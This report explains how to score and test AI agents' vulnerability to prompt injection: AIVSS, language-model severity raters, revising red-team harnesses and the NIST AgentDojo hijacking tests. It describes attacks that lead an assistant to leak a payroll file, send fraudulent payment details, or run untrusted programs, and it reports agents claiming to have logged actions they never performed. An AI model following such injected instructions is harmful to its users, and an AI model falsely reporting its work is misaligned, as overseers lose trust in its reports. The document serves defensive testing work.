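These figures probably overstate the disagreement in everyday work, because the researchers picked difficult cases. The participants also rated alone, whereas assessments at work involve about ten people on average. People who had used CVSS for longer did no better, so more experience isn't an obvious remedy. Those who consulted the official documents while rating did do better, but about 30 percent of the participants had never read them. None of the weaknesses involved an AI system, where raters have fewer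 precedents.

### A scoring scheme for AI agents

The AI Vulnerability Scoring System (AIVSS) from OWASP tries to add what CVSS leaves out about AI agents. Huang (2026), in *OWASP AIVSS Project Announces the Release of v0.8 Scoring System*, dates version 0.8 to March 2026. The assessor starts with a base score *B* from CVSS 4.0, which replaced the scope question with separate ratings of the damage to other systems. The assessor then rates ten features of the agent as 0, 0.5 or 1, including its freedom to act without approval, the power of its tools, its long-term memory and how much its behaviour varies from run to run. The sum of these ratings is *F*, and

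AIVSS = (*B* + (10 − *B*) × *F*/10 × *T*) × *M*.

*T* is 1 if attackers already use the weakness, 0.97 if someone has shown a working attack and 0.5 if no attack is known. *M* is 1 for weak or missing safeguards, 0.83 for partial ones and 0.67 for strong ones.

In one of OWASP's examples, an attacker uses several conversations to steer an agent towards a different goal, which makes its results inaccurate. The CVSS score is only 2.1, but with *F* = 6.5, *T* = 0.97 and *M* = 1, the final score is 7.1. OWASP concludes that most of this risk comes from the agent's freedom and memory, so restricting those would help more than fixing the underlying flaw.

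This is useful advice, but the formula has several problems. It weights all ten features equally, so controlling an agent in ordinary language adds as much to the score as giving it powerful tools. It still omits the attack's measured success rate. If all the findings on one agent share the same values of *F*, *T* and *M*, the formula keeps them in CVSS's order and only pushes the scores closer together. OWASP's ten examples range from Low to Critical under CVSS, but under AIVSS seven are Critical and three are High. A company with ten such findings would have less help in deciding which to fix first.

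Rating the safeguards as strong multiplies the score by 0.67, so even the maximum score of 10 becomes 6.7, which is only Medium. An assessor who trusted the original tests of the defences that Nasr and colleagues later broke could have rated one of them as strong and lowered a Critical weakness to Medium. OWASP describes the 0.67 as provisional and plans to adjust it as organisations report their experience.

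Small differences between assessors also affect the score. If a second assessor rated four of the ten features half a point lower in OWASP's 2.1 example, the final score would fall from 7.1 to 5.5. To find out how often this happens, researchers would have to give many assessors the same findings, as Wunder and colleagues did for CVSS. OWASP's reported survey of its contributors doesn't test agreement between raters, because they ranked ten broad kinds of risk by severity and didn't score individual findings.

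The survey report emphasises that the average ranks of the ten risks were close together, and treats this as a sign that the risks depend on each other. Disagreement among the contributors could also produce close averages, because opposite rankings average out to the middle. The contributors ranked manipulation of an agent's goals among the three most severe risks, but the report puts it last in a list it describes as being in descending order of severity.

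### Language models as severity raters

Companies receive more reports of weaknesses than their staff can rate, so researchers have tried to automate the work. *VLAI* (2025) describes a trained classifier that used only short descriptions of weaknesses and matched the later official severity level about 85 percent of the time. In *From Description to Score* (2025), Jafarikhah, Thompson and colleagues had general-purpose models rate more than 31,000 published weaknesses. The best model, GPT-5, averaged about 79 percent accuracy across the eight CVSS questions. If its errors were independent, it would answer all eight correctly for only about 15 percent of weaknesses.

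Real reports are longer, and their writers often earn more for a more severe finding. In *Narratives Mislead*, Feng, Li and Zhang (2026) tested eight models on 240 reports from Huntr, a platform that pays people for finding flaws in AI software. The best combination of model and instructions matched the published severity level for 49.6 percent of the reports, compared with 39.2 percent for always answering "Medium". With every model and every style of instruction, at least 45 percent of the scores were too high. When the instructions included a worked example, no model recognised more than one of the 25 reports rated Low.

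Feng and colleagues studied four reports closely and found three recurring mistakes. The models treated possible consequences as if they had happened, treated serious damage as a change of scope, and assumed the worst when information was missing. For example, one report described a flaw that let attackers overwrite files, and it also mentioned what they might do next. The official rating recorded no loss of confidentiality, but every model that gave a usable rating scored that loss as high. A tester who writes that a rude reply "could lead to" a lawsuit might therefore get a higher score from a model without showing any more harm.

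An accuracy of 50 percent is less bad than it looks, because the human ratings are uncertain too. In the study by Wunder and colleagues, people who rated the same cases again chose the same severity level only 57 percent of the time, though the cases were selected to be difficult. Their changes went up and down about equally often, whereas the models tended to rate severity too high. Averaging several ratings reduces random errors but not a bias that the ratings share.

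The eight models are also old. GPT-4o and DeepSeek-R1 were among the strongest, and the researchers tried current models on only four reports. In one, an account's email address could be changed without a password. Claude Opus 5.5 inferred that an attacker could take over the account, which the reporter hadn't claimed, and gave a score of 6.1. When the researchers rearranged the report to separate the demonstrated effect from the reporter's claims, the model's score fell to 4.2. The two published ratings, 3.5 and 8.1, were further apart than the model's two scores.

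A report on an unrepaired flaw can help attackers, so confidentiality is another practical problem. Rodriguez-Cardenas, Lu and Gourley (2026), in *On Predicting Vulnerability Severity Using In-Context Learning*, found that a small model on a company's own computers could predict CVSS scores from program code almost as well as the best cloud service. Using a local model makes automated rating more private, but the ratings are not necessarily accurate.

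There is less evidence about rating attacks on AI systems. *On the Validity of Traditional Vulnerability Scoring Systems for Adversarial Attacks* (2024) used GPT-4o, a Llama model and Perplexity AI to score 56 attacks on language models under CVSS and three other schemes. For each question it averaged the three models' answers and rounded the result. An average of 5 could come from three answers of 5 or from answers of 1, 5 and 9, so readers need the separate answers to judge how reliable the average is.

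### For and against a single score

A company with 300 findings can't debate each one at length, but a shared scale helps it separate the obviously urgent from the trivial. It also lets testers, managers and customers discuss the problem in the same terms. Most of the users whom Wunder and colleagues surveyed found CVSS useful, even though an overwhelming majority agreed that scores differ between raters. Without a score, somebody would still have to decide what to repair first, perhaps less consistently and without written reasons.

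One objection to CVSS scores is that a single number hides the judgements behind it. Two findings that both score 7.1 may need different repairs if one comes from a flaw in the code and the other from an agent with too much freedom. The decimal also suggests a precision that the ratings don't have. One survey participant said, "While I like CVSS for the questions it asks, I dislike the scoring".

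A sensible compromise is to use scores for a rough first sorting and publish the answers that produced them. OWASP advises against ranking findings by decimals within the same severity level. It is also developing a decision tree for AI agents, in which a series of questions leads to an action instead of a number. Whichever method a company uses, it should base expensive decisions on the facts of the finding as well as its score.

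### What a finding should record

A finding should contain enough detail for someone else to rate it again. For the file leak, the tester might record:

| Item | Example |
|---|---|
| Precondition | An employee asks the assistant to summarise new mail, and the assistant can send attachments without approval |
| Access | Anyone who can email the company; no account or inside knowledge needed |
| Action achieved | The assistant sent a private file to an outside address |
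| Reversibility | None, because the company can't recall the file |
| Evidence | Complete records of all 1,000 attempts, including the 5 successes, with the model version, settings and permissions |

Reversibility should have its own entry because two equally frequent failures can do very different amounts of harm. Leaking employees' salaries to a stranger is worse than deleting a file the company can restore from a backup, because the leak can't be undone.

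Feng and colleagues suggest two further entries for software reports that would also suit reports on AI systems. The first quotes consequences that the tester claims but hasn't demonstrated, such as blackmail with the stolen data. Raters leave this entry out of the score. The second lists facts that the test didn't establish, such as whether the company's live mail filter would have stopped the email. If the company later changes the filter or gives the assistant a new tool, its staff can see which entries are out of date and rate the finding again.

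## How repeated revision of a test exposes its errors

A reported success rate of 33 percent looks the same whether the assistant is weak, the judge counts refusals as break-ins or the mock inbox loses part of the mail. To find out which it is, somebody has to read the records, trace the mistakes and repair the test:

1. Run the test and keep the complete record of every attempt.
2. Read a random sample of the recorded successes and a separate random sample of the recorded failures.
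3. Trace each wrong result to its cause: the attack, the delivery, a target set up differently from the live one, the judge or the severity rating.
4. Change that one part.
5. Rerun the test and read new samples.

Testers should draw the samples at random, because otherwise they open the records that surprise or annoy them. The sample of failures also has to be larger than one might expect. Suppose a tester reads 60 of the 670 emails that the harness recorded as failures and finds every verdict correct. By the 3/*n* rule, up to about 5 percent of the recorded failures, or more than 30 emails, could still be missed successes.

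*SecOPD* (2026), a paper on training models to resist injections, reports that the trained model was marked wrong on 46 maths problems that the original model had got right. This looked like damage to its reasoning, but when the researchers read the 46 answers to trace the cause, they found a reasoning error in only four. Twenty answers had switched to an unrelated problem and ten were incomplete. The other twelve were correct, but the scoring program had failed to extract them or had rejected their format. Better training might help with the first three faults, but the last requires fixing the scoring program.

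A tester should change one part at a time because a detail that seems minor can decide the result. In *The Surface You Test Is Not the Surface That Breaks*, Sakib, Haque and colleagues (2026) ran AgentDojo on 13 models and changed only whether the malicious text appeared in a tool's output or in the description that tells the model what the tool does. With Gemini-3-Flash, the attack success rate was 8.8 percent when the text was in the output and 74.6 percent when it was in the description. With GPT-4.1, the rate was 54.9 percent in the output and 6.8 percent in the description. In 35 of the 78 possible pairs of models, moving the text reversed which model had the higher attack success rate. If the researchers had also replaced the judge between the two runs, they couldn't have told which change caused the difference.

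On AgentDojo, *SecOPD* gave the trained model room for 32,768 tokens of text but the original model only 16,384. The extra room may not have affected the results, but a rerun with equal limits would be needed to find out.

### Rescoring before attacking again

A tester who suspects the judge's scores are wrong can have a new judge score the stored responses, without running new attacks, as in the Garak study by Erez and colleagues. If the tester changes the judge and also runs new attacks, they can't tell whether a different result comes from the target or the judge.

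Suppose the company updates its assistant and replaces the judge in the same month. It reruns the 1,000 emails, and the success rate falls from 33 to 4 percent. To separate the effects of the two changes, the company uses the new judge to rescore the responses from before the update. Their success rate is now 5 percent, so 28 of the 29 percentage points came from replacing the judge. The remaining point is a difference of ten emails, which could easily be chance.

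Rescoring only works if the harness has stored enough of each run. *Human-on-the-Bridge* (Bousetouane, 2026) reports that some agents claimed to have logged or updated something without calling the tool for it. The agents' replies alone would not have revealed this, but a complete record shows whether the agent called the tool. Bousetouane, who works for the company behind the test software, therefore reports such findings separately from model judges' scores. The harness should also store the judge's version and instructions, since a judge that runs on a commercial model can change too.

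Some faults require rerunning the test. If the assistant never received an email, the record is empty, and no judge can work out from it how the assistant would have responded.

### Control tests

A control test is a run whose correct result the tester knows in advance. For the email assistant, four control tests would catch most of the faults that matter. The company should repeat all four after every revision, because fixing one part of a harness can break another.

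Attacks that are known to work should succeed against a copy of the assistant without its defences. If they fail there too, their failure against the defended assistant doesn't show whether the defences work. Bhagwatkar, Kasa and colleagues (2025), in *Indirect Prompt Injections*, tested the "Sanitizer", a second model that removes suspicious instructions from whatever a tool returns. No attack on GPT-4o in AgentDojo succeeded with the Sanitizer, while the same attacks succeeded 58 percent of the time without a defence. This is evidence that the Sanitizer stops these attacks, but not that it would stop a better attacker, and the researchers call the benchmark's attacks weak.

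A harmless input should not count as an attack. The company could send the assistant a supplier's invoice with no hidden instructions and check that the judge reports no attack. The benchmark ASB can count harmless actions as attacks. On ASB, the Sanitizer lowered the attack success rate only from 69 to 16 percent. Bhagwatkar and colleagues attribute the remaining 16 percent to "attack tools" that do something harmless or return harmless-looking text, since ASB counts any use of those tools as a successful attack.

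The testers should also be able to find a weakness that the company has planted. For example, the company might instruct a copy of the assistant to trust every email that mentions a certain project, without telling the testers. Noumi and colleagues define a test's recall as the share of the target's real weaknesses that it finds. Nobody can calculate this for a real system, because nobody knows all its weaknesses, but the company knows how many it planted. If the testers find six out of ten planted weaknesses, their recall for those weaknesses is 60 percent, with a 95 percent confidence interval from 26 to 88 percent.

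Finally, the assistant should still complete ordinary tasks. A detector that Bhagwatkar and colleagues tested on GPT-4o reduced the attack success rate from 58 to 8 percent, but it also reduced the share of ordinary tasks completed without an attack from 83 to 41 percent. As a control, *Render Before Reading* runs the same schedule of tasks without the injection, so the runs with and without an attack differ only in the injection.

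### Four rounds of the email test

In the first round, the harness reports 330 successes out of 1,000.

A tester then reads all 330 records. Only 45 are real successes, and the other 285 are refusals that quote the attacker. The tester also reads a random fifth of the remaining 670 records, 134 records, and finds one success that the judge missed. That suggests about five missed successes and a total of about 50, although a sample this small can't rule out 20 or more missed successes. The company replaces the text-matching judge with a check of what the assistant did and rescores all the stored records. The new score is 50 successes, or 5 percent.

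While reading the 134 recorded failures, the tester noticed that in 40 of them the model's input contained no malicious email. A search of all 1,000 records found 200 such cases, in which the mock inbox had lost the email. Without them, the result is 50 out of 800, or 6.25 percent. The number of successes is the same, but the rate goes up because the lost emails no longer count as failed attacks. The 200 emails are still untested, so the company should repair the inbox and send them again. If the inbox lost mainly long emails, their success rate could be quite different from that of the other 800.

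This repair would also have made a correction based on the old judge's error rates inaccurate. The old judge's false-positive rate was 30 percent across all 950 failures, but none of its 285 false positives came from the lost emails, since the assistant had nothing to refuse. Among the 750 failures whose emails arrived, the false-positive rate was 38 percent. A tester who removed the lost emails but kept using 30 percent would calculate a success rate of almost 19 percent, three times the real rate. The tester therefore has to measure the judge's errors again after each repair.

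In the last round, the company hires an attacker who can revise his emails after seeing how the assistant responds. The company gives him ten of the 50 goals on the original list and allows up to 20 emails for each. He achieves seven, of which five are minor, such as getting a rude reply. In the two severe cases, the assistant sends the payroll file to an outside address and sends a customer a payment request with the attacker's bank details.

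| Round | What changed | Result | What the result measures |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Nothing yet | 330 of 1,000 (33%) | Emails that the text-matching judge marked as successes |
| 2 | The judge | 50 of 1,000 (5%) | Emails on the list that really succeeded |
| 3 | The treatment of lost emails | 50 of 800 (6.25%) | Emails that really succeeded, among those that arrived |
| 4 | The attacker | 7 of 10 (70%), 2 of them severe | Goals achieved within 20 revised attempts |

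The assistant was the same throughout. Correcting the judge lowered the result and removing the lost emails raised it, so a company can't assume that repairing a test will always change the result in the same direction. The 70 percent measures a share of goals rather than emails, so it isn't a further correction of the 6.25 percent. On a chart of all four figures, the assistant's security would seem to improve and then get much worse.

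The company can make a fairer comparison by regrouping the old records. If the emails on the fixed list had achieved two of the same ten goals, the increase from two to seven would be a rough estimate of what the attacker gained by writing and revising his own emails. It would be rough partly because the list had lost some of its 20 emails per goal.

### The NIST hijacking tests of January 2025

The US AI Safety Institute at NIST, now called CAISI, revised a real test in similar ways and published the results in January 2025. The target was an agent based on Anthropic's upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a model from October 2024, so the figures show how a test changed rather than how current models perform.

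The staff started with AgentDojo and spent several days improving it. They fixed bugs in its standard scenarios, enabled it to run tests in parallel and connected it to Inspect, a testing framework from the UK's AI institute. According to the public record of the revised version, the U.S. AI Safety Institute's *AgentDojo-Inspect*, the staff also removed some low-quality tasks, and the original project has adopted most of the bug fixes. Neither account gives success rates before and after the repairs, so outsiders can't tell how much the bugs distorted the results.

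The staff then added attacks that AgentDojo had lacked. For one, they gave the agent command-line access to a simulated computer and injected an instruction to download and run a program from an untrusted address. Other injected instructions were to send large amounts of the user's data, such as all of the cloud files, to a stranger. Another was to write a personalised email to everyone the user was due to meet, with a link supposedly leading to meeting notes. All three kinds of attack often succeeded, and even a perfect score on the original tasks would not have shown a company whether its agent could resist them.

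New attacks changed the results most. The upgraded Sonnet resisted the known attacks much better than the previous version had. The staff and testers from the UK institute then wrote new attacks for this model, using a random part of the user tasks in AgentDojo's office setting, and measured their success on the remaining tasks. The best existing attack succeeded 11 percent of the time and the best new one 81 percent. The model was the same in both cases, so the results from the old attacks had greatly understated how vulnerable it was.

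The staff measured the 81 percent on tasks they had set aside, so it can't come from attacks that exploit details of the tasks used to write them. The new attacks also worked in the travel, banking and Slack settings. If the staff picked the strongest attack by its results on the reserved tasks, 81 percent is probably a little too high, but this could hardly explain a gap of 70 points.

They also found that success rates for the five injection tasks, which averaged 57 percent, varied widely. Attacks often got the agent to run a malicious program, which would do serious harm because it could open the way to many other attacks. Attempts to steal and delete the user's largest files succeeded less often.

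Finally, they tried each attack 25 times instead of once, and the average for the five tasks rose from 57 to 80 percent. That is a modest rise for 25 tries, presumably because some scenarios were much harder than the rest. The 81 percent above is a separate result, from better attacks on a different set of tasks.

### The test since then

CAISI has continued this work. In its account of the later hijacking competition, it reports that a separate evaluation found DeepSeek's models easier to hijack than leading American ones. A January notice in the Federal Register (2026) cites CAISI's research as demonstrating the risk of hijacking. The competition's results followed in March, according to *Your AI Agent Can Be Compromised. You'd Never Know* (Dziemian, 2026), a post from the organiser, Gray Swan.

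When researchers replayed the competition's attacks on other models, those that had worked on a robust model were particularly likely to work on weaker ones, but not the reverse. A company that wants a reusable set of attacks should therefore collect them from the most resistant system it can test.

*AutoDojo* (Ma, Li and colleagues, 2026) automates the step for which NIST needed a team of people. It uses a search attack that gets very little feedback. The attacking model receives a count of the user requests each injection hijacked, but no information about which defence it faces.

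On GPT-4o-mini, the detector PIGuard stopped all the standard attacks but only 72 percent of those found by the search. Five defences had kept the success rate of the standard attacks near zero, and four of them did worse against the attacks from the search. The exception was Progent, which limits the agent's actions to those the user's request calls for. A developer can rerun this kind of test after each change to a defence, whereas repeating it with human attackers would be slow and expensive.

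### How revision can mislead

Each time testers repair a test, they can bias the result in the direction they prefer, often without noticing. The most common way is to repair only unwelcome results. A developer who reads the 330 reported successes and deletes the 285 false ones gets 45 out of 1,000, or 4.5 percent. Every deletion is justified, but the developer never checked the recorded failures, which included five missed successes and 200 lost emails. Correcting those errors too would have raised the figure to 6.25 percent. A tester who is paid for each finding has an incentive to push the figure up instead.

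The maths audit in *SecOPD* has the same weakness, because it covers only problems that the scoring program marked right for the original model and wrong for the trained model. The program may also have rejected correct answers from the original model, so crediting the trained model with its twelve correct answers would be fair only if somebody checked the original model's rejected answers in the same way.

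Bhagwatkar and colleagues faced a similar temptation with ASB, since the flaw they found made their own defence look worse. The flaw is real, but repairing a benchmark affects every defence tested on it. They released corrected versions of the benchmarks with new baseline results so that others can compare defences under the same rules.

Judges can also be fitted too closely to a few examples. Suppose a tester has 20 labelled responses and tries ten versions of the judge's instructions, each with a true accuracy of 80 percent. If the versions make mistakes independently, there is about an even chance that at least one gets 19 or 20 right. If one does, the tester keeps it and reports that the judge is at least 95 percent accurate, although its true accuracy is still 80 percent.

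The same thing can happen with attacks. NIST's new attacks were written for Sonnet, so a lower success rate on a second model would not have shown that the second model was more secure. The attacks might have suited it less well. A company that spends months attacking its own assistant and then tries the resulting emails on a competitor's product will tend to make the competitor's product look more secure.

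A revised test may also no longer be comparable with its earlier versions. The documentation for the Inspect version of *AgentDojo* gives results for the same attack on the same models in the original and the adapted harness:

| Model | Original: attacks | Inspect: attacks | Original: ordinary tasks | Inspect: ordinary tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o (May 2024) | 47.7% | 31.4% | 69.1% | 68.8% |
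| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 7.3% | 8.5% | 88.7% | 83.3% |

GPT-4o completed almost the same share of ordinary tasks in the original test and the Inspect version, but attacks on it succeeded 16 percentage points less often in the Inspect version. The documentation doesn't explain the difference. Revised tasks may be part of the reason, since the original result dates from June 2024 and the Inspect version uses tasks from a later release, 1.2.1. Someone comparing the two scores could easily conclude that OpenAI had made the model safer.

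Replacing single messages with conversations can have an even larger effect. SC Media's *Cisco study finds major frontier models susceptible to multi-turn prompt injection attacks* reports on tests of 15 models. Attacks on GPT-5.4 succeeded 2.7 percent of the time with single messages and 24.7 percent in conversations. For Amazon's Nova Micro, the rate was 64.9 percent with single messages and 30.9 percent in conversations. If Amazon had switched from single messages to conversations between two versions, the attack success rate would have fallen by more than half, and Nova Micro would have appeared more secure even if the model had not changed.

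### Safeguards for a revised test

Setting some cases aside before revision begins is the best protection against overfitting. The tester develops the attacks and the judges on one part of the material and measures them on the rest, as NIST did. Sakib and colleagues used this method to test whether they could predict which place each model was weaker in, a tool's output or its description. They chose the weaker place using three of AgentDojo's four settings and tested that choice on the fourth, repeating this until each setting had served as the test.

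The choice was right 77 percent of the time. It produced an average attack success rate of 44.0 percent, compared with 37.5 percent for always attacking through the output. Choosing after seeing the results for the fourth setting would have given 46.5 percent, but about 2.5 points of that apparent 9-point gain would not have carried over to a new setting.

If a tester checks the reserved cases after every revision and keeps whichever version scores best, the tester is gradually tuning to those cases too and will need new ones.

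Another safeguard is to announce a change before seeing its effect. For the lost emails, the company could say that it will not score any attempt where the malicious text is missing from the model's input, whether the old verdict was success or failure. Nobody could then change the rule just because the result was disappointing.

The company can set thresholds for action in the same way. According to SC Media, Cisco recommends delaying a model for review if the success rate of the most effective techniques rises by more than three percentage points. A threshold that small needs a large test. Even with 1,000 independent attempts on each version and a true success rate of 20 percent for both, the measured rates will be within about 3.5 points of each other 95 percent of the time, so some models would be delayed by chance alone.

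Every version of the attack list, the harness and the judge should have its own number, and reports should give these numbers with the results. Old versions also have to remain usable, which is harder when attacks are secret. The documentation for the Inspect version says that the stronger attacks from the joint American and British work are not public, so outsiders can repeat the test with the older attacks but not with the ones NIST wrote.

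Finally, the company can keep a set of attacks, such as the 800 emails that arrived, and run it unchanged alongside the new set, with the same judge, each time it updates the assistant or the test. If the old emails' success rate stays near 6 percent while the rate on the new test is 70 percent, the test has changed. If the old emails' rate falls from 6 percent to 1, the assistant has probably become better at resisting them. Like any fixed list, the unchanged set will gradually become less useful as a measure of security, but the company can still use it to compare old results with new ones.

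An unchanged test set has to be run several times, because an agent doesn't always respond the same way. In Bousetouane, experts write difficult situations once, and software then replays them on each agent or version. Bousetouane ran each configuration ten times and reported the median score. A median is steadier than a single run, but it can hide failures that occur in a minority of runs. An agent that gives away the payroll file in four runs out of ten may still have a good median. For severe failures, the company should report how many runs went wrong.

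### When to stop

The company has to decide separately when to stop repairing the test and when to stop looking for weaknesses. It can stop repairing the test once the control tests give the correct results, a fresh random sample contains few wrong verdicts, and the remaining errors are too small to change the decision. After the last round of the email test, the company doesn't need to know whether the list's success rate is 5 or 6 percent before it stops the assistant from sending attachments without approval. But if a customer's contract required a rate of no more than 5 percent, whether the company had met that limit would depend on the 200 lost emails.

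Knowing when to stop searching is harder. In *Learning-Based Automated Adversarial Red-Teaming for Robustness Evaluation of Large Language Models*, Wei, Chen and colleagues (2025) end their automated search when it reaches its budget or when further attacks add little coverage. They measure coverage as the share of six threat categories in which at least one attack has worked. One success in each category brings coverage to 100 percent, and further attacks cannot raise it, however many weaknesses remain. Stopping when coverage levels off could therefore end a search far too early.

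The results from Wei and colleagues also show why a lack of new findings is weak evidence of security. On GPT-OSS-20B, an open OpenAI model, their method found 47 weaknesses. With the same budget, human experts found 12, a set of templates found 18 and another automated tool found 23. They report that their method kept finding new weaknesses after the others had largely stopped. The human experts must have missed at least 35 of the 47. The method's own developers made the comparison, and the counts depend on when two attacks qualify as separate weaknesses, but the general problem doesn't depend on the exact figures.

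New findings can become rare because few weaknesses are left or because the testers keep trying the same things, as happened with the attack tools that reused one successful technique. Planting known weaknesses can help testers tell which is the case. Suppose they find six of ten planted weaknesses and nine real ones. If the real ones are equally hard to find, the nine are about 60 percent of the total, so there are about 15 real weaknesses and six remain. This estimate is crude because the true share they find could be anywhere between 26 and 88 percent, which means the total could be as low as 10 or as high as 34. The estimate will also be too low if the planted weaknesses were easier to find than the real ones, which is likely when the person who planted them could think only of familiar tricks.

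Even so, if the testers report nothing new for a month while four planted weaknesses remain undiscovered, the company knows the testers are stuck. Giving the same people more time with the same methods probably won't help much. The company would do better to bring in testers with a different background, or to give the current ones a different way into the system.
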